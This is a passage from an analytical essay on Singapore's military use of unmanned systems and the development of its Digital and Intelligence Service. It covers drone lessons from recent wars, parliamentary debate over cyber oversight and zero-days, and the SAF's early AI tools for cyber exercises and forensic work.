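In 2025 Ng told the House that the patrol boats could warn other vessels with lights, sirens and loudspeakers, and could fire "when justified" with a remote gun system. The word "remote" suggests that a person ashore controls the gun, although Ng did not say so. If that is right, the boats steer themselves but depend on a person to fire.

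The manpower saved depends largely on how many boats one person can supervise. With three eight-hour shifts a day, four boats need 12 operators if each boat needs its own, but only three if the navigation software is good enough for one person to watch all four. Better AI could strengthen the manpower argument most by letting each operator supervise more boats, but neither minister said how many one operator supervises or how many people maintain the boats.

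The boats took years to enter regular service. In 2017 Ng said that the Navy was putting them into operation, and in 2019 that they would begin patrolling the following year. In 2021 they were still due to complete their sea trials. He announced the first deployment for 2022 and full operation for 2024, and in March 2025 he said that they were patrolling the Singapore Strait. The pandemic, which delayed many of MINDEF's projects, may explain part of the delay. The SAF may be able to buy small drones much faster, but a boat that steers itself among tankers needs long testing, and its crewed equivalents must keep sailing in the meantime.

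### From saving people to learning from war

By 2023 the ministers based much of their case for unmanned systems on recent wars. Ng told the House that Azerbaijan had used drones to destroy Armenian air defences, artillery and armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine had attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with nine aerial drones and seven sea drones, damaging at least two ships. He expected the real change to come when armed forces used weaponised drones in large numbers.

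In the same speech he said that about half the Navy's vessels would eventually be unmanned. He did not give a date or say how the Navy counts its vessels. Unmanned vessels could make up half the fleet without doing half the work or replacing half the sailors, because the Navy could reach that share by buying many small unmanned boats and keeping all its crewed ships. The two kinds can also work together, as with the Multi-Role Combat Vessel, a crewed "mothership" that controls several unmanned craft.

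Under the plans for 2024, more of the force would use drones. Navy ships would carry small surveillance drones by the second half of the year, and soldiers on foot would use even smaller ones to see what lay just ahead. The Army had also asked an NSman who flew drones as a hobby to help refine its tactics, including how to launch drones from an armoured vehicle. His contribution illustrates Chan's later point that drones need people with different skills.

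By 2025 the SAF was reorganising around drones. The Air Force was setting up an Unmanned Aerial Systems Warfare and Tactics Centre to develop ways of fighting with drones, and the Army was setting up a Drone Accelerator for Rapid Equipping (DARE) to get air and ground drones to its units. A third body, the SAF Counter-UAS Development and Operations group, would defend against hostile drones. Ng cited an estimate from the Kyiv School of Economics that Ukraine could now make four million drones a year, a hundred times as many as before the war.

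Ng used the Houthi attacks near the Red Sea as an example of how expensive it is to defend against drones. He said that 100 drones would cost the attacker about $15 million and the defender nearly $250 million, about 17 times as much. He did not say whether these were US or Singapore dollars.

The comparison leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $2.5 million to save a warship is worthwhile the first time, but an attacker who can afford to keep sending drones may exhaust the defender's missiles or budget. Ng mentioned cheaper defences in 2024, including jammers and ordinary rifles with computerised sights, and in 2025 he admitted that there was no comprehensive solution.

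Chan's answer in 2026 was a "high-low" mix of expensive conventional systems and cheap ones from the commercial market, especially drones and digital tools. He gave the example of low-cost drones for maritime security. He also said that the SAF could not use a missile against every drone, and that soldiers would practise countering drones at a new shooting range in Bedok Camp.

He still listed manpower among Singapore's enduring constraints, so he had not dropped the older argument. But the two arguments can lead to different purchases. An armed force that wants to reduce the number of servicemen it needs will favour machines that replace them, such as the unmanned minehunting system. One that wants to fight as Ukraine does may add thousands of drones to its existing units, along with people to fly them, repair them and shoot down the enemy's. That could be the right choice even if it did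 not reduce the number of servicemen needed, and even if Singapore's birth rate recovered.

The Army's new infantry battalion reflects both aims. *No change in number of NSFs in leadership roles* (Wong, 2026) reported in November that each rifle company will have five platoons instead of three, two sections that specialise in unmanned systems, and four types of drones. Chan expected units to become smaller, but said that the SAF would train about as many commanders as before, since smaller teams that fight further apart each need a leader. If a unit of 90 with 30 commanders shrinks to 60 and keeps all its commanders, it has 30 other soldiers instead of 60 for the rest of its work, including launching and repairing the drones.

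## The growth of the Digital and Intelligence Service

The Army could give drones to its existing battalions, but the SAF had to build new units for cyber defence. Between 2017 and 2022, it went from having a cyber organisation within the ministry to having a fourth armed service, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). Although the DIS now has an AI centre, most of its history is about guarding networks and gathering intelligence, and it had no dedicated AI unit until 2024.

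### The steps before the service

Ng announced the Defence Cyber Organisation (DCO) in March 2017, soon after hackers had stolen the personal data of 850 people from a MINDEF system connected to the internet. He told the House to expect more such attacks, and said the SAF had always kept its classified and operational networks off the internet. The DCO would monitor the networks round the clock, look for weaknesses and detect break-ins. A Deputy Secretary, a senior civil servant, would lead it, and officers ranked colonel or above would command its four formations. It would eventually have about 2,600 soldiers, which Ng called a significant increase, though he did not give the earlier figure. According to Shephard Media's *Singapore setting up Defence Cyber Organisation*, the DCO would also lead cybersecurity for the defence industry and, when necessary, support the Cyber Security Agency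 (CSA), the civilian body for national cyber defence.

By 2020 the plan had grown into an integrated cyber command, which Ng called as important as raising another service. He expected the work to take some years. He said a country has a limited number of potential aggressors on land, at sea and in the air, but the question "Who is the enemy?" could have many more answers in the cyber domain. The Chief C4I, who headed the SAF's command, control, communications, computers and intelligence community, would be accountable for the new command. Like the service chiefs, the Chief C4I would report directly to the Chief of Defence Force, the SAF's top commander.

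In 2021 Ng said that the Chief C4I now commanded a new Cybersecurity Task Force. In the same speech, he said he expected the Digital Factory to let MINDEF build and deploy software up to three times faster. The ministry would also move to cloud computing, which he called a big decision. A commercial cloud would handle administration and maintenance from mid-2021, while classified information would go on separate cloud systems inside MINDEF's and the SAF's premises. The Digital Factory and the cloud move are not AI projects, but an armed force that wants to run AI on secret data needs programmers it can trust and computers that outsiders cannot reach.

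### The case for a fourth service

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ng told Parliament that the SAF needed a fourth service. He started with hybrid warfare, in which an attacker combines physical force with means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. His examples included ransomware that caused fuel shortages on the US east coast, a hacked payment system at Iranian petrol stations, and years of cyberattacks on Ukraine. Singapore's intelligence sources had found no such campaign against the country, but Ng wanted to start early because he believed waiting for an attack would cost far more.

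These cases show that a digital attack can empty petrol stations, but preventing one is not necessarily a job for soldiers, and ransomware is usually a matter for the police and civilian agencies. Ng (2022), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading*, addressed this in August by distinguishing the thousands or even millions of daily cyber threats from the few aimed at undermining Singapore's sovereignty or security. The DIS would guard against orchestrated attacks of that kind by states or groups such as terrorists. The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply in the first hours of an attack, when nobody may know whether a gang or a government is behind it.

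Ng also argued that becoming a service would make the C4I community directly answerable for defending Singapore in the digital domain. For over 20 years it had mainly supported the other services, much as logistics units do, by supplying intelligence and keeping communications secure. Its image analysts had worked at a coalition headquarters in Kuwait from 2014 to 2016, during the campaign against ISIS. The accountability argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Chief C4I already reported directly to the Chief of Defence Force, and in 2020 Ng had presented that arrangement as the way to make someone accountable.

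The new status probably mattered more for recruitment. Ng expected it to improve career prospects considerably, and a talented programmer may well be more attracted to a service she could one day lead than to a branch that supports other people's operations. He also wanted data scientists, psychologists, linguists, anthropologists and geographers, a mix closer to the staff of an intelligence agency than of an AI laboratory, to help the DIS understand who might want to harm Singapore and how.

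Ng also said that if the digital force was "figuratively" a battalion, the SAF needed a few brigades, perhaps even a division. He gave no headcount for the new service. In most armies a battalion has between a few hundred and about 1,000 soldiers and a brigade has several thousand, so the 2,600 soldiers planned in 2017 would already have been much more than a battalion. The DCO may still have been far short of its target after five years, Ng may have been counting only part of it, or he may not have had a particular number in mind.

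### The law and the questions in Parliament

Parliament passed the bill on 2 August 2022. The legal change was modest. The *Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Act 2022* (Parliament of Singapore, 2022) inserts "digital and intelligence service" next to "air force" in the SAF Act and adds the new chief to the list of service chiefs. The chief also gets a seat on the Armed Forces Council, and the President has discretion over the appointment, as with the other services. The Wills Act also needed an amendment so that its definition of a soldier would cover the DIS. The DIS provisions that Ng explained to the House cover its status and leadership, not whom it may monitor.

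Two opposition Members supported the bill but asked about safeguards on the Digital and Intelligence Service. Tan (2022), in *The Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Bill*, asked for clear regulations on surveillance and investigations, especially in peacetime. Giam (2022), in *The SAF Bill*, asked what would stop the service from turning its tools on citizens, and suggested that MINDEF report confidentially to a cross-party committee of Parliament. This would be a middle way between publishing everything and relying on audits, because elected Members could question the service's activities without revealing them to an enemy.

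Giam raised a harder problem about "zero-days", software flaws that the maker has not yet found or fixed. If the DIS discovers one, it can keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's network. But Singapore's own power stations and banks may run the same software, and they stay exposed until the maker fixes the flaw. In the United States, an agency that wants to keep such a flaw secret must justify doing so to a board of senior officials, and Giam proposed something similar for Singapore. He assumed that the DIS would build offensive capabilities, but said he would not ask the minister to confirm it.

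The replies reported by Mothership (2022) were mostly about staffing. MP Don Wee asked how MINDEF would compete for scarce technology workers. Ng called this a "serious challenge" and said someone who joined the DIS could rise to lead it or even become Chief of Defence Force. MINDEF would compare its pay with the technology industry's. When Giam asked whether the DIS would worsen the private sector's shortage of these workers, Ng agreed that the shortage was acute and said the government would try to bring more people into the field.

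Another Member, Alex Yam, asked about leaks and whether servicemen who had handled sensitive data should have to wait before working for foreign governments. He also worried that other soldiers might see the DIS as a comfortable posting. Ng answered that recruits needed the right values and that Singaporeans would form the core of the service. Mothership's report did not include a reply on oversight or zero-days, though Ng may well have given one.

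Giam had also asked how the DIS would divide the work with the CSA and the government's other technology agencies. At a ceremony in March 2025, Ng said that the agencies must work together but that responsibility for external threats "falls squarely on the SAF", because if something happened "fingers will be pointed our way". This leaves open who has the authority to tell a power company to disconnect its network in an emergency.

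### What became of the promises

Ng had promised to set up the DIS by the last quarter of 2022, and MINDEF says it was established on 28 October. In February 2023 Ng told Parliament that a Digital Ops-Tech Centre (DOTC), where software engineers and data scientists would write software for the SAF, would be operational in 2024. He said a "digital range", with virtual copies of the country's networks on which the DIS could practise against simulated attacks, would be complete in 2026.

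The DOTC appears to have met its target date. MINDEF (2024) reported that a Senior Minister of State visited it on 30 October 2024 and watched demonstrations of products it had already launched. A year later, the DOTC described sending SAF software engineers to Exercise Wallaby for the first time, to improve tools during the exercise. This is a good argument for having programmers in uniform, because an engineer on site can fix overnight what might take an outside supplier weeks.

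The range is less clearly on schedule. In 2023 the whole range was due to be complete by 2026, but in February 2026 MINDEF said that its first phase would be operational that year. The project may have been delayed or expanded. MINDEF did not give a date for the later phases.

In 2023 Ng said that more than 350 conscripts had signed on to two work-learn schemes, which let them earn credits towards a university degree while serving in cyber or digital jobs. The older scheme began in 2018, so this was only roughly 70 people a year, or about one in 250 of the SAF's conscripts. Ng also reported a 40 per cent increase in applications but gave no starting number, so it is unclear how many more people applied.

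By March 2025 the SAF had also deployed about 500 NSmen (former conscripts) in cyber, software, AI and cloud jobs across two new DIS commands, Ng said. If each served two weeks a year in peacetime, together they would do the work of only about 20 full-time staff. They are more valuable for what they learn in their civilian jobs, and because the SAF can mobilise them all at once in a crisis.

### The 2025 commands and the AI Centre

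Shephard Media's *Singapore commissions its Digital Intelligence Service* lists four original commands, one of which combined the SAF's networks with its cybersecurity task force. In March 2025 Ng announced that the DIS would separate the two.

The Defence Cyber Command took over cybersecurity, including what remained of the 2017 DCO. MINDEF gave it two new groups, one to help the CSA protect essential services and another to provide early warning of cyber threats. The SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command kept the networks and gained the DOTC and the SAF AI Centre. Putting programmers, networks and AI staff under one commander should help the SAF develop software that its networks can run.

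The resulting structure shows roughly where AI fits. The descriptions of the first three commands below come from the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Our Commands*.

| Command | Main work | AI in its published role |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Intelligence Command | Intelligence for early warning and SAF operations | None mentioned |
| Digital Defence Command | Electronic protection and psychological defence | None mentioned |
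| DIS Training Command | Training in areas such as cyber defence and intelligence | None mentioned |
| Defence Cyber Command | Defending MINDEF's and the SAF's networks, and helping to defend national ones | Tools for exercises and investigations |
| SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command | Networks, software and IT | The SAF AI Centre, and AI skills at the DOTC |

The table probably understates the use of AI in intelligence, where MINDEF has the most reason for secrecy. But in the public record, AI appears as one of several technologies in one command and as an aid to people in another.

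Ng called the AI Centre "new" in his budget speech, although MINDEF said the same day that the SAF had established it in 2024. The centre's three tasks are to encourage new uses of AI, speed up adoption, and build up the SAF's own expertise. Its head, Shawn Kan, named safe, reliable and robust AI as a focus, according to GovInsider. That focus can conflict with the task of speeding up adoption, because ensuring that a promising tool is reliable may require more testing before it is used. MINDEF has not said whether the centre can stop another part of the SAF from using a tool the centre considers unsafe.

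More public detail is available about AI work elsewhere in the defence establishment. In March 2025 DSTA and DSO announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI, supported by AI Singapore, to train large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, for local use. GovInsider reported that MINDEF also wanted generative AI to support commanders' decisions. DSTA's more modest example was speech recognition that lets a soldier enter information by voice while holding a rifle.

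At the ceremony for the two commands, Ng warned against being "enticed by hype or false hope" when buying cloud computing, 5G and AI, because sellers had large commercial interests. He then listed the DIS's and MINDEF's partners, including Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which had just signed a contract to help develop a cloud for MINDEF. In 2022 Giam had asked how the DIS would keep contractors from leaking secrets, and recalled that Edward Snowden was a contractor when he leaked files from the US National Security Agency. A Singaporean core does not fully remove the risk of leaks if foreign companies help to build the systems.

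### AI tools and sector teams in 2026

In February 2026 Chan told Parliament that the Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC) would become a Test and Experimentation Centre, keeping its abbreviation. The SAF had set up the centre in 2015 to train cyber defenders, and it would now also try out new technology. CyTEC is part of the first phase of the digital range.

MINDEF's account of this change gives the most concrete description of AI in the DIS. CyTEC built an AI tool that suggests routes an attacker might take into a network, and planners used its suggestions to write scenarios for the national cyber defence exercise in November 2025. Pioneer's *AI Joins the Fight in National Cyber Defence Exercise* reported that more than 33 organisations took part, and that the simulated attacks disrupted a 5G network, power supply and rail operations. This is a sensible place to start with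 AI because planners can discard an absurd suggestion without any harm.

CyTEC was also experimenting with AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, to investigate break-ins. The agents look for anomalies and do repetitive forensic work, which frees people to hunt for intruders. Mistakes matter more here, because an intruder the software overlooks may stay in the network for months. There is still a good case for trying. In 2025 Ng had told the new commands that hackers needed about two months to develop an attack in 2018 and 2019 but only five days by 2023, and that AI might cut this to minutes. He admitted that he did not know where the figures came from, but if they are even roughly right, people who read logs by hand will often be too late.

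Under the other measure, the DIS would organise regulars and NSmen with cyber skills into Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams, each matched to a sector of essential services. FCC Singapore's *MINDEF to Deploy Sectoral Cybersecurity Teams to Help Protect Essential Services* named telecommunications, energy and transport among the sectors and said deployment would begin in June. The teams would support the CSA, and MINDEF wanted them to prepare defences before incidents as well as respond to them.

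These teams work on cyber defence, with no stated role for AI, and they make good use of conscription. Few armed forces can call up a telecoms engineer who knows how the country's phone networks fail. But many of the best candidates for a telecoms team probably work for telecoms companies. In a serious attack on the phone network, their employers would need them at the same time as the SAF, and calling them up could take them off the systems they know best. Between attacks, the teams could still do a great deal of good by finding weaknesses before attackers use them.
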